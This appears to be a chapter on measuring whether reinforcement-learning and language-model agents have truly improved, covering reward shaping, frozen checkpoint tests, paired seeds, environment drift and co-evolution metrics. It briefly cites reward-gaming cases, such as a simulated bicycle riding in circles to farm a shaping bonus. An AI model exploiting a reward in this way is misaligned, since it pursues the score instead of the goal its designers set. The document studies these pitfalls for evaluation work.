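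A designer can also give partial credit for intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues trained a language model on a single problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Before this training, the model solved the problem in 3.9 percent of attempts. Training with a reward only for the correct final answer raised this to 10.2 percent, while training with partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2 percent. Because they trained and tested on the same problem, the gain shows that partial credit helped the model learn this solution, but it is little evidence that the model improved at mathematics in general.

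Partial credit worked less well for Prakash and Buvanesh. Two of the methods they tried score an intermediate step by how much it raises the chance of finishing the solution. If no attempt ever succeeds, that chance is zero both before and after the step, so the step earns no credit. Clay and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying in advance which steps would earn credit. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) bases partial credit on a reference solution for each task, which also doesn't require the model to have succeeded before.

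Partial credit can also lead an agent away from the goal. In the experiment with the film quotation, Clay and colleagues tried rewarding wording that came close. This helped the unmodified model, which rose from under 1 percent to nearly 50 percent. But the version that could already produce the quotation ended up giving the exact wording less often than with the strict reward, probably because a near miss earned almost as much as an exact match.

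### Potential-based shaping

The CoastRunners case had already raised the question of which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered it with a theorem. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which might say how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an additional reward of

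F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. According to the theorem, any policy that is best with this additional reward is also best without it, and the reverse. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in general. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* allows for exceptions only where the designer knows more about the particular environment.

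The proof is short if we add up the additional rewards over an episode. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. With discounting, the two still cancel exactly, and after *T* steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the first state and *s*_T the last. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. Every policy that starts in the same place gains or loses the same amount, so their order can't change.

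Toryn Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, illustrates this with a bicycle on a line of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move along the line loses 1 point, the final move to the goal earns 100, and rewards are not discounted. To encourage progress, the designer could add 3 points for every move to the right. But then a move right followed by a move left earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so the bicycle does best by going back and forth forever. The same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen quotes. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

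With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, and 9 for the goal, a move to the right still earns 3 extra points, but a move to the left now loses 3. We can compare a rider that goes straight to the goal with one that turns back once on the way.

| Reward scheme | Straight to the goal | Turns back once |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 97 | 95 |
| With 3 points for each move right | 106 | 107 |
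| With potential-based reward | 106 | 104 |

The simple bonus makes the rider that turned back look better. The potential-based reward raises both scores by 9 and leaves the difference at 2.

In a frozen test, two checkpoints that start in the same place should therefore lose the same number of points when the tester removes a potential-based reward, so the gap between them should stay the same. If the gap changes, either the reward was not potential-based or the two runs ended in states with different potentials. The runs can easily end in such states when a time limit stops one agent halfway, because that agent keeps the points for the distance it has covered.

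The berry reward fails this test because an agent that picks 30 berries loses more points than one that picks 10. To make the reward potential-based (ignoring discounting), the designer would have to take back all the berry points at the end of each day. The agent would still get a point when it picked a berry, which might help it learn, but berries would add nothing to its daily total.

Removing even a potential-based reward can set an agent back in an adaptation test. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) considered agents that estimate the future reward for each action in each state. He proved that adding a potential-based reward affects their learning in the same way as adding the potentials to their initial estimates. The reward therefore acts as a head start, and an agent whose initial estimates did not include the potentials has to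 correct its estimates once the reward is removed.

Suppose such an agent has learned to ride the line with the potential-based reward. At the second position, it estimates that moving right is worth 104 and moving left 102. When the designer removes this reward and lets learning continue, each move to the right earns 3 points less than the agent expected. Its estimate for moving right falls towards 101 or lower, and the agent soon turns back. A frozen copy would ride straight to the goal. In this case, a drop in performance shortly after removal comes from the agent's continued learning and doesn't show that it lacked the skill.

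The theorem guarantees that the best policy is the same with and without the additional reward, but not that an agent trained from scratch will find that policy in either case. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. This time grows far more slowly if the estimates are optimistic enough and the world has no randomness. A well-chosen potential can provide that optimism, so an agent may need potential-based rewards while learning a skill but not afterward.

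## Comparing the right agents and calculating the gain

A frozen test of the forest agent needs four scores. The tester runs the January and June checkpoints with the berries in place, then runs both again without them. All four runs should use the current version of the forest, because it may have changed since the January scores were logged.

The agents also need the same settings. Training software often makes an agent act at random some of the time, and less often as training goes on, so scores in a training log can rise just because the agent takes fewer random actions.

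Suppose the average daily scores are:

| Checkpoint | With berries | Without berries |
|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 1 |
| June | 30 | 12 |
| June minus January | 20 | 11 |

The *gain in skill* is the new agent's score minus the old agent's, both measured without the easy rewards. Here it is 12 − 1 = 11 points a day, or 2.2 deer. The developer had claimed a gain of at least two deer a day, so these averages meet the claim.

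The June checkpoint led by 20 points with berries and by 11 without them, so 9 points of its lead depend on the berries. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an *interaction*.

The test needs all four scores. The June checkpoint's two scores show that it loses 18 points without berries, but an agent that hadn't improved since January could lose 18 points too. Comparing the January score with berries to the June score without them gives a gain of 2, which combines the agent's improvement with the effect of removing the berries. If the tester used an untrained agent instead of the January checkpoint, the result would include everything the agent had learned before January.

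If a developer tests many June checkpoints without berries and reports only the highest score, that score tends to be too high. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each score has a *standard error* of 1 point, meaning that chance typically moves it about 1 point from its true value. The highest of the 20 scores will then be about 1.9 points too high on average. The developer can avoid this by choosing a checkpoint before seeing the scores or by testing the top-scoring checkpoint again on new days.

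### Why 11/20 is not the share of the rise due to hunting

In the log from the ordinary forest, June's 30 points came from 25 berries and one deer, and January's 10 all came from berries. Hunting therefore accounts for only 5 of the 20 extra points, or 25 percent, rather than the apparent 11 points, or 55 percent.

The figures differ because removing the berries changes how the agent spends its day. The June checkpoint had spent most of its time picking berries. Without them, it had more time to hunt and caught 2.4 deer a day instead of one. It lost 25 points from berries and earned 7 more from deer, a net loss of 18. The January checkpoint lost 10 points from berries and earned 1 more from deer, a net loss of 9.

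For the same reason, the 9 points that depend on the berries are fewer than the 15 points the berries contributed to the rise. When the berries disappeared, the June checkpoint's advantage in hunting grew from 5 points to 11, which offset 6 of those 15 points.

An agent that never hunts while there are berries could produce the same table. If the June checkpoint picked 30 berries a day and caught nothing, its score with berries would still be 30, and it might catch 2.4 deer a day without them. Hunting would then account for none of the original rise, although the gain in skill would still be 11 points.

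It is better to report the gain in points or deer, without a percentage, alongside a log of where the points came from in the ordinary forest.

### Checking the altered forest

Removing the berries may also make hunting harder. Deer might come to the bushes to feed, for example, and become scarce when the bushes are gone. The tester can check for this with a human player or a short script that ignores berries and chases the nearest deer.

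If the script catches three deer a day in both forests, the removal hasn't affected hunting. If it catches three with the bushes and only one without, hunting is harder in the altered forest, and both checkpoints may be better hunters than their scores suggest. The script's score also helps put the checkpoints' scores in context, since the June checkpoint's 12 points are impressive if the script earns 15 and much less so if it earns 60.

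*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on, and the agents consistently failed. People play the simplified games easily, so the changes didn't make the games impossible. The study concludes that the agents had relied on shortcuts. In the table-tennis game Pong, for instance, the opponent's movements follow the ball in a fixed way, so an agent may learn to watch the opponent instead of the ball.

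To test whether the agent performs worse only because the forest looks unfamiliar, the tester can put the berries back and remove something that gives no reward, such as flowers. The flowers should be about as common and as visible as the berries, so removing them changes the view by a similar amount.

If the June checkpoint's score falls from 30 to 29 without flowers, the agent still performs well when the scenery changes. If the score falls to 20, almost any change may hurt the agent's performance, and its 12 points without berries may understate how well it hunts. The January checkpoint needs the same check, because the longer an agent has trained in one forest, the more its policy may depend on that forest's details.

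### Using the same random seeds

A simulator uses random numbers to set details such as where the deer start. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the sequence of random numbers, so two runs with the same seed start in the same forest. If the two checkpoints get different seeds, one may have a day surrounded by deer while the other has none nearby. Giving them the same seeds removes much of this luck from the comparison.

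If *X* and *Y* are the two agents' scores on the same day, the variance of the difference is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The covariance is positive if both agents tend to do well on the same days. With separate seeds it is zero.

Suppose the tester compares the June checkpoint with a July checkpoint that also hunts. Each agent's daily score has a standard deviation of 8 points, and with shared seeds the correlation between their scores is 0.75. The daily difference then has a standard deviation of 5.7 points with shared seeds and 11.3 with separate ones. Over 200 days, the standard error of the average difference is 0.4 with shared seeds and 0.8 with separate ones. With separate seeds, the tester would need 800 days to reduce the standard error to 0.4.

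*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) examined this method in an economic simulation. Shared seeds gave more precise comparisons than separate seeds when the outcomes were positively correlated, but not when they were uncorrelated.

Shared seeds would help less when comparing June with January. The January checkpoint catches a deer only about once in five days, so its score is usually zero however many deer are nearby. If its daily score has a standard deviation of 2 and the correlation is 0.5, the difference has a standard deviation of 7.2 with shared seeds and 8.2 without. With shared seeds and 200 days, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain of 11 would be about 10 to 12 points, or 2 to 2.4 deer. That is just enough to support the developer's claim about these two checkpoints.

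The two runs can also diverge during a day. Once the agents act differently, the simulator may use random numbers at different rates in the two runs, so the deer in one forest start to move differently from those in the other. Assigning each random number to a particular time step, instead of taking the next one from a single sequence, reduces this problem.

### Repeating the training

Two hundred days can show fairly precisely how these two checkpoints differ, but not whether training in the forest usually teaches agents to hunt, because another training run might produce a very different agent. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, warns that the same algorithm in the same environment can behave very differently from one seed to another.

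To make a claim about the training method, the developer has to train several agents independently, save a January and a June checkpoint of each, and calculate a gain for each pair. Suppose ten agents have an average gain of 11 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The 95 percent confidence interval is

11 ± 2.26 × 5/√10 ≈ 11 ± 3.6

or about 7.4 to 14.6 points. (The factor of 2.26 comes from the *t* distribution for ten observations. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because ten agents give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.)

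The whole interval is above zero, so the training seems to improve hunting on average. But the interval is equivalent to 1.5 to 2.9 deer a day, which isn't enough to establish an average gain of at least two. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, the developer would need about 100 agents to establish that. With five agents, the interval would run from 4.8 to 17.2 points.

If a tester runs each of the ten pairs for 200 days, the 200 results from one pair all come from the same training run, so they give little information about how the next run would turn out. Treating all 2,000 results as independent observations would give an interval of about 10.6 to 11.4 with the figures used above for June and January, which is roughly nine times too narrow.

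Even a correct interval describes only the average. If five agents gained 16 points and the other five gained 6, the average would be 11 and the standard deviation about 5, although no agent gained close to 11. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends plotting the individual runs. It says that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed, as they would be if one agent in ten became an excellent hunter and the others learned nothing.

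*Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, is stricter. It found that 95 percent bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, couldn't be trusted with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm in each environment. That figure applies to comparing several algorithms over a set of environments, so it isn't a minimum for every removal test.

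With too few runs, a tester can also miss a real gain. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs to limit this risk. If the true average gain were 3 points and the standard deviation still 5, a *t*-test on ten agents would detect the gain only about 40 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 24 agents.

Training 24 agents is easy in a small grid world but often too expensive with a large language model. A developer who can afford only one training run can still test the resulting checkpoint thoroughly, but should make claims only about that checkpoint.

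### Forty-eight seeds, one edit

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, thoroughly tested one modified agent. The agent was Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, working in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It alternated between "days", when it worked, and "nights", when it looked for faults in its own record and tried out changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

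It found that it often reasoned for so long that its reply reached the limit of 512 tokens (short pieces of text) before naming an action, which wasted the step. After several failed attempts, it found a change to one of the 1,184 tables of weights that made this less frequent.

Fan and colleagues then ran the edited and unchanged agents on the same household tasks, with 48 new seeds for each task. The agent had seen none of these tasks at night. The random numbers used for each reply depended only on the task, the repetition and the step, so they stayed matched even after the two agents began to act differently.

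The edited agent completed 45.2 percent of its attempts and the unchanged one 41.6 percent. The difference is 3.6 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9 to 5.2. Only the edited agent succeeded in 15.5 percent of the pairs with the same task and seed, and only the unchanged one succeeded in 11.9 percent. With a few dozen pairs, the unchanged agent could easily have had the higher success rate.

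Fan and colleagues averaged the 48 attempts at each task before comparing the agents across tasks, which avoids the mistake of counting every attempt as independent. They then randomly reversed the sign of each task's difference, 100,000 times, to see how often chance would produce an average difference this large (*p* < 0.0001). They fixed the tasks, the seeds and this test before running any attempts.

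Using many seeds was worthwhile. An earlier check on 256 practice tasks, with one attempt per task for each agent, measured an improvement of 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.1. That is close to the final figure but could have been due to chance. On another night, the agent's completion rate rose in its own small tests but not on practice tasks it hadn't used to develop the edit, so it discarded that edit.

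But the 48 seeds repeat only the household tasks, not the self-editing process. In four nights the agent kept one edit, on the second night, and found nothing better on the last two. This is good evidence that this edit helps with tasks of this kind, but very little evidence about how often such an agent would find a useful edit. Fan and colleagues describe their result as multi-round, continual self-improvement, although only one of the four rounds improved the agent.

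It is also unclear which skill improved. The share of steps without an action fell from 45.9 to 39.5 percent, so the edited agent may have completed more tasks only because it ran into the token limit less often. A tester could raise the limit for both agents and run them again. If the edited agent then lost its lead, it had become better at working within the limit rather than at household tasks.

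### A lead before there were any skills

Two runs of the same agent can differ by chance alone. Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026) measured such a difference in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*. Their agent operates desktop software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. After each round of tasks, a language model reviewed the agent's actions and wrote reusable instructions, called skills, into a library that the agent could consult in later rounds. In a control run, the same agent did the same tasks with a library that stayed empty.

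Hu and colleagues did this for four applications, with 15 to 26 tasks each, repeating every set of tasks 20 to 40 times. In both runs, the agent had no skills to consult during the first five rounds. This gave them four average scores for each application, one from each run before the skills became available and one from each run after. The table shows the lead of the run with the evolving library over the control run, in percentage points. We calculated the last column by subtraction.

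| Application | Lead before skills | Lead after skills | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editor) | −4.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| VLC (media player) | 4.7 | 18.6 | 13.9 |
| Writer (word processor) | 9.1 | 11.8 | 2.7 |
| Thunderbird (email program) | −6.7 | 12.4 | 19.1 |

In Writer, one run led by 9.1 points before the agent had any skills. Anyone who saw only the later scores would have attributed an 11.8-point gain to the skills.

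Subtracting the early lead leaves a gain of 2.7 points, which may be too low. The subtraction assumes that the lead would have lasted, which is reasonable if something permanent differed between the two runs, such as how their machines were set up. If the lead was luck, it would probably have faded without any skills, and 11.8 points would be the better estimate.

Luck could plausibly explain the difference. Each run made 115 attempts at the Writer tasks in the first five rounds, and if the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 7 points. With only one run of each kind per application, we can't tell which estimate is closer to the true value. Hu and colleagues therefore call their comparison descriptive and don't run a significance test.

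The skills probably helped, since after they became available, the run with the library was ahead in all four applications, including the two where it had been behind. But the agent repeated the same tasks in every round, so part of the improvement may come from instructions useful only for those tasks.

### Testing along the whole learning path

A held-out test uses tasks the agent did not see in training, so the agent is not rewarded for remembering particular tasks. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, ran such tests throughout learning. They gave language models 20 rounds to improve at board games without any change to their weights. After each round of training games, the model reviewed the results and could revise a collection of programs and notes that it kept for later games.

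In the main chess experiment, every saved version of this collection played 16 training games and 12 held-out games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at reduced skill levels. It also played 12 games against a stronger setting. The model never received the results of these last 24 games. The score is the average number of points per game, with 100 for a win and 50 for a draw.

| Model | Held-out score at the start | Average for rounds 16–20 | Gain |
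|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 35.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0 | 36.9 | about 37 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's final score was about half of Claude Fable 5's, but it improved by about the same amount. Several other models hardly improved, and a few got worse. Gains against the stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent.

Twelve games give only a rough starting score. Fable's 37.5 percent corresponds to 4.5 points out of 12, and its standard error could be as large as 14 percentage points. Combined with the uncertainty from the 60 later games, this could make the 95 percent interval for its gain as wide as 6 to 65 percentage points. The scores from the rounds in between can show whether an unusually bad start made the gain look larger.

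A final score can also mislead. In Go, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially until the last round, when it made an error in one of its own programs and its score fell sharply. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have hidden most of what it had learned.

The tester also cannot rely on signs that the agent is using what it has learned. Claude Opus 4.8 used its saved programs and notes successfully in about 60 percent of the relevant Go decisions in the early rounds and 93 percent later. Over the same period, its held-out score fell from 40 to between 10 and 25.

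Singh and colleagues also tested agents on NetHack, where Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 points in the first three checkpoints to about 6,000 in the last five. Each checkpoint played ten new games. All the models played the same ten, so they can be compared fairly with each other, but Singh and colleagues note that a change from one checkpoint to the next may partly reflect easier or harder games. Running the first checkpoint on the last fifty games would separate the agent's improvement from differences in the games. The scores were also heavily skewed. At checkpoint 10 the average was 9,015, and three of the ten games supplied 69 percent of the total.

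In one case, Singh and colleagues tested the effect of something the agent had learned by removing it. GPT-5.6 Sol had lost a training game after a bad queen move on its third turn, and added that move to a list of moves for its chess program to avoid. When the same position came up in a held-out game two checkpoints later, the program played a different move. With the entry deleted, it made the bad queen move again. The entry therefore caused the better move, but it could help only in exactly the same position.

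The overall gains are harder to attribute because the models used a lot of computation to review games and write programs, and they might have written some of the same programs without playing. Singh and colleagues suggest a control in which a model uses the same amount of computation on its programs and notes but receives no feedback from games.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, isolated the value of experience more directly. They had seven language models work for hours on improving programs and other models, then picked a point about halfway through each run. From there, one copy of the agent continued normally, while another received the same half-finished solution but had its memory and notes erased and all comments deleted from the code. Across 32 tasks, they scored the next solution each copy saved from 0 to 1 and compared the results.

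Experience raised the average scores of six of the seven models, with gains ranging from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. The average for the seventh, Kimi-K2.7-Code, fell by 0.013 because a few unfinished solutions scored zero. Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest of the six gains but the best results overall. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have needed its earlier experience less because it could find a good next step without that experience.

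## When the environment changed and the agent did not

The 11-point gain measures the agent's improvement only if both checkpoints hunted in the same forest. Suppose the January checkpoint scored 1 point in January and the June checkpoint scored 12 in June, but someone updated the simulator between the two tests and made the deer tamer. Tamer deer are easier to hunt, so the update may account for some of the 11 points.

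To measure the gain in skill, the tester runs the January checkpoint in June's forest, where it scores 4 points a day. The June checkpoint scores 12 there, so the gain in skill is 12 − 4 = 8 points a day. The other 3 points of the increase came from the change in the forest. Eight points are worth 1.6 deer, so the developer's claim of at least two extra deer a day would now be false.

### Running both agents in both worlds

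The tester can also run the June checkpoint in January's forest. Suppose it scores 7 there.

| Checkpoint | January's forest | June's forest |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 4 |
| June | 7 | 12 |
| June minus January | 6 | 8 |

Both the agent and the forest change between the scores of 1 and 12. Only the agent changes within a column, and only the forest changes within a row.

The June checkpoint outscores the January checkpoint by 6 points in January's forest and by 8 in June's. The tamer deer in June's forest add 3 points to the January checkpoint's score and 5 to the June checkpoint's. We could therefore split the total rise of 11 points into 3 from the deer and 8 from the agent's improvement, or 5 from the deer and 6 from the agent's improvement. Neither split is more correct, because a better hunter benefits more from tame deer. It is best to report both gains and say which forest each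 comes from.

The run in the old forest can also change what the developer can justifiably claim. If the June checkpoint had scored 1 there, it might have learned to catch only tame deer, or the old forest might have been too unfamiliar.

This comparison requires a saved copy of the old environment, including the simulator version, its settings and any opponents. If only the old checkpoint was saved, the tester can still measure the agent's gain by running the old and current checkpoints in the new environment.

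### Richer resources, changing tasks and leftover files

When an environment becomes richer, scores tend to rise on the same date for every agent, including a random agent and a simple script. A developer can detect this by running one frozen agent every week, since only luck or a change in the environment can change its score.

Richer resources can also make a lead look bigger. If the bushes carry three times as much fruit, an agent that picked 10 berries a day may pick 30, and one that picked 20 may pick 60. The better agent's lead then grows from 10 berries a day to 30, although neither agent has changed.

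A training schedule, or curriculum, deliberately changes the tasks as the agent trains. *Automated curriculum learning for embodied agents a neuroevolutionary approach* (2021) describes such schedules, including one in which agents chase prey that gradually become faster. The agent's score may fall at each new stage even though it is hunting better than before. If a schedule returns to easier tasks after a series of failures, the score rises because the tasks are easier. If it always chooses tasks that the agent solves about half the time, the success rate stays near 50 percent whatever the agent learns.

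These effects appear in a log as jumps in the score whenever the difficulty setting changes. Testing every checkpoint on one fixed set of tasks taken from all stages solves this problem. The stage an agent has reached is a poor substitute for this test, because tasks can differ in several ways at once and may have no single order of difficulty.

Some environments keep changes made in earlier episodes. Our hunter might leave a pit that catches deer in later episodes, and a language-model agent might leave a script or a file of answers on the computer where it works. The score then rises with the number of episodes since the last reset and drops when someone resets the environment, and this can happen even if the agent is frozen.

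To check whether leftover files explain the gain, the tester starts both checkpoints from the same clean copy of the world. The tester can also run the old checkpoint in the world the new one left behind. If the old checkpoint then does as well as the new one, the files may account for the whole gain.

Whether such files count as drift depends on the claim being tested. The board-game agents that Singh and colleagues tested were supposed to learn by writing programs and notes, so deleting those files would have removed the skill. The tester has to decide in advance whether the files are part of the agent or the environment.

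### The Red Queen effect

An opponent is also part of an agent's environment, and it may be learning too. The Elo system, which rates players from the results of their games, makes the consequence easy to calculate. If players A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. If players A and B are both rated 1,000, each wins half the time. If both improve to 1,400, each still wins half the time, so their scores don't reflect the 400 points each has gained. If A stays at 1,000 and B drops to 800, A's score rises to 76 percent even though A hasn't improved.

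This is the *Red Queen effect*. The biologist Leigh Van Valen named it in 1973 after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) recount in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* that he had found a constant extinction rate within each group of species, although one would expect the rate to fall as a group accumulates useful adaptations. He proposed that the rate stays constant because each species' improvement makes life harder for the others.

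Two populations can also keep changing without either getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, if one population mostly plays paper, the other does well by switching to scissors. The first then switches to rock, the second to paper, and so on. Every switch improves the score against current opponents, but eventually both populations return to strategies they had abandoned.

Cartlidge and Bullock therefore consider graphs of a population's score against its current opponents "effectively meaningless" as evidence of progress. The same problem arises when researchers evolve prompts for language models by making the prompts compete. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) notes that a score against current rivals can't establish progress by itself, and uses a separate reference measure to track it.

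### Matching current agents against old opponents

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way around the problem while they were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. In their method, called CIAO ("current individual versus ancestral opponent"), the researcher waits until the run ends, then matches the best individual from each generation of one population against the best opponent from that generation and from each earlier one. Biologists can rarely arrange such contests, but in a simulation the researcher only has to save copies of the best individuals from each generation.

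The following invented table shows how often pursuers catch evaders, in percent.

| Pursuer | Evader 100 | Evader 200 | Evader 300 | Evader 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 100 | 50 | | | |
| Generation 200 | 65 | 50 | | |
| Generation 300 | 80 | 65 | 50 | |
| Generation 400 | 90 | 80 | 65 | 50 |

The training log would contain only the last figure in each row, which is always 50. But the first column shows that pursuers became much better at catching the evaders of generation 100. The evaders improved too, since the pursuer of generation 400 catches later evaders less often than earlier ones.

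If both populations had been cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, the bottom row might have been 50, 20, 80, 50. The latest pursuer would beat the evaders of generation 300 and lose to those of generation 200, whose strategy happened to counter its own.

### Tartan plots

Cliff and Miller drew such tables as grids of shaded squares. They expected steady progress to produce a smooth change from dark to light, and regular cycling to produce diagonal bands. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 of these plots in published work. Eight showed progress, four were nearly uniform, and ten were irregular patchworks, which they called tartan. None of the 22 had regular bands.

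Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling. To test this, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved pairs of populations that played rock–paper–scissors for 256 generations. At first, each player had only a probability for each move, and mutations usually changed its play slightly. The populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal bands, which became clear after some image processing.

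They then replaced the players with small programs that chose each move based on the opponent's last move. A mutation could now change a player's behaviour abruptly or have no effect. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot had a tartan pattern.

A third experiment kept the programs but chose parents at random, regardless of score. Selection no longer favoured winning strategies, so the populations only drifted, and the plot again showed a tartan pattern.

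Cartlidge and Bullock could tell irregular cycling from drift only by looking at the moves. When scores affected reproduction, rock in one population was consistently followed by paper in the other. When they didn't, one population's moves gave no clue to the other's. A tartan plot therefore shows that progress was not smooth, but leaves the reason open. (The researchers compared the plots by eye, so a statistical measure might separate the two cases.)

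### Progress against current, past and new opponents

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of progress. *Local progress* means doing better against current opponents, *historical progress* means doing better against past ones as well, and *global progress* means doing better against opponents in general, including new ones.

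A CIAO plot can reveal historical progress but not global progress. The difference mattered in a 1998 experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano trained some simulated robots against all past champions of the opposing side. These robots became more reliable against their ancestors' opponents, but in some conditions they lost to robots that had trained without those champions.

Nolfi and Floreano also extended the ancestral test to opponents from later generations. In this *master tournament*, the champion of every generation meets every opposing champion, so a run of 500 generations requires 250,000 pairings. Researchers still use such tournaments. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) reports a tournament of a million matches between ten generations on each side.

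Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen devised the dominance tournament, which they used in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011). A new champion counts as progress only if it beats every earlier champion that has passed the same test. This method requires far fewer matches, but it discards most of the information about who beats whom.

Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, sampled every tenth generation, which cut the number of pairings from 250,000 to 2,500. Their creatures, built from jointed blocks, competed to be closest to a cube. In one run, a champion from around generation 110 could beat every sampled champion that the other population produced. A newer creature still replaced it, because the newer one beat the current opponent by a wider margin. The newer creature then lost to opponents its predecessor could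 have beaten.

Even the later opponents in a master tournament come from the same run, so Miconi and Channon also matched their champions against opponents from other runs. They compare judging a creature by opponents from its own run to confusing the training set with the test set. Several champions that had beaten every opponent in their own run did much worse than others against these outsiders. One population had such undefeated champions, but after the early generations it was weaker against outsiders than a population that had none.

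### Predators whose scores fell as they improved

Simione and Nolfi evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations. A predator's score, between 0 and 1, was higher the sooner it caught its prey, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's.

The researchers' ordinary algorithm evaluated every robot against all 80 current opponents. Their new "generalist" algorithm evolved ten robots against only ten opponents for 100 generations at a time, then tested them against all 80 and discarded the robots that had improved only against those ten. A simplified version took less care in choosing the ten opponents and ranking the robots. The table shows the last generation for which the researchers reported progress, based on five runs of each algorithm.

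| Algorithm | Historical: predators | Historical: prey | Global: predators | Global: prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 130,000 | 140,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Simplified generalist | 140,000 | 140,000 | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Ordinary | None | None | None | None |

With the generalist algorithm, the predators' average score against contemporary prey fell over the run. The final predators scored about 0.25 against the final prey but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. A developer who saw only the training scores would have concluded that the predators were getting worse.

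The zeros for the ordinary algorithm are less certain than they look, because five runs might not reveal slow progress. One of its comparisons for global progress was significant, but with so many comparisons that could easily be chance. The test for global progress also used opponents from the end of the same run. But a separate test against robots evolved by other algorithms supports the conclusion. The generalist robots did better against opponents from the ordinary algorithm than against opponents from their own.

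*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) later compared four algorithms on a predator–prey task. All four led to global progress in the long term, but they differed greatly in how fast the robots progressed and how often they slipped back. A generalist method did best.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI faced the same measurement problem in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated area with boxes and ramps that both teams could move and lock in place. The hiders gained 1 point when all of them were hidden and lost 1 point when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Apart from a penalty for leaving the area, the two teams' rewards therefore added up to zero, however skilled both became.

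The agents went through six phases. They began by running and chasing, and after about 25 million games the hiders learned to build forts from boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, so the hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the area. Then the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the fort, and the hiders began locking every box before the seekers could move.

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned this last defence. Baker and colleagues think that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

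Baker and colleagues considered other measures and found problems with each. Elo ratings can show that agents beat their earlier versions, but not whether the agents have learned a new skill or improved an old one. Recording how far the boxes moved doesn't show where the agents took them. So the researchers built five tests outside the game and compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that had no earlier training and agents that had trained with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

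| Test | What the agent had to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many boxes had moved out of sight on each side | Slightly worse than the agent trained to explore |
| Lock and return | Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both |
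| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as the untrained agent, but learned slightly more slowly |

The shelter result doesn't mean that the hiders couldn't build a shelter, though it is surprising given that they had built forts in millions of games. Except in object counting, Baker and colleagues reset the last layer of each network and trained it further on the new task, so they were testing how well the agents adapted rather than what the frozen networks could do. They suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the game to be reused in further training. The differences were small and most tests had only three runs per agent, so the evidence is modest either way.

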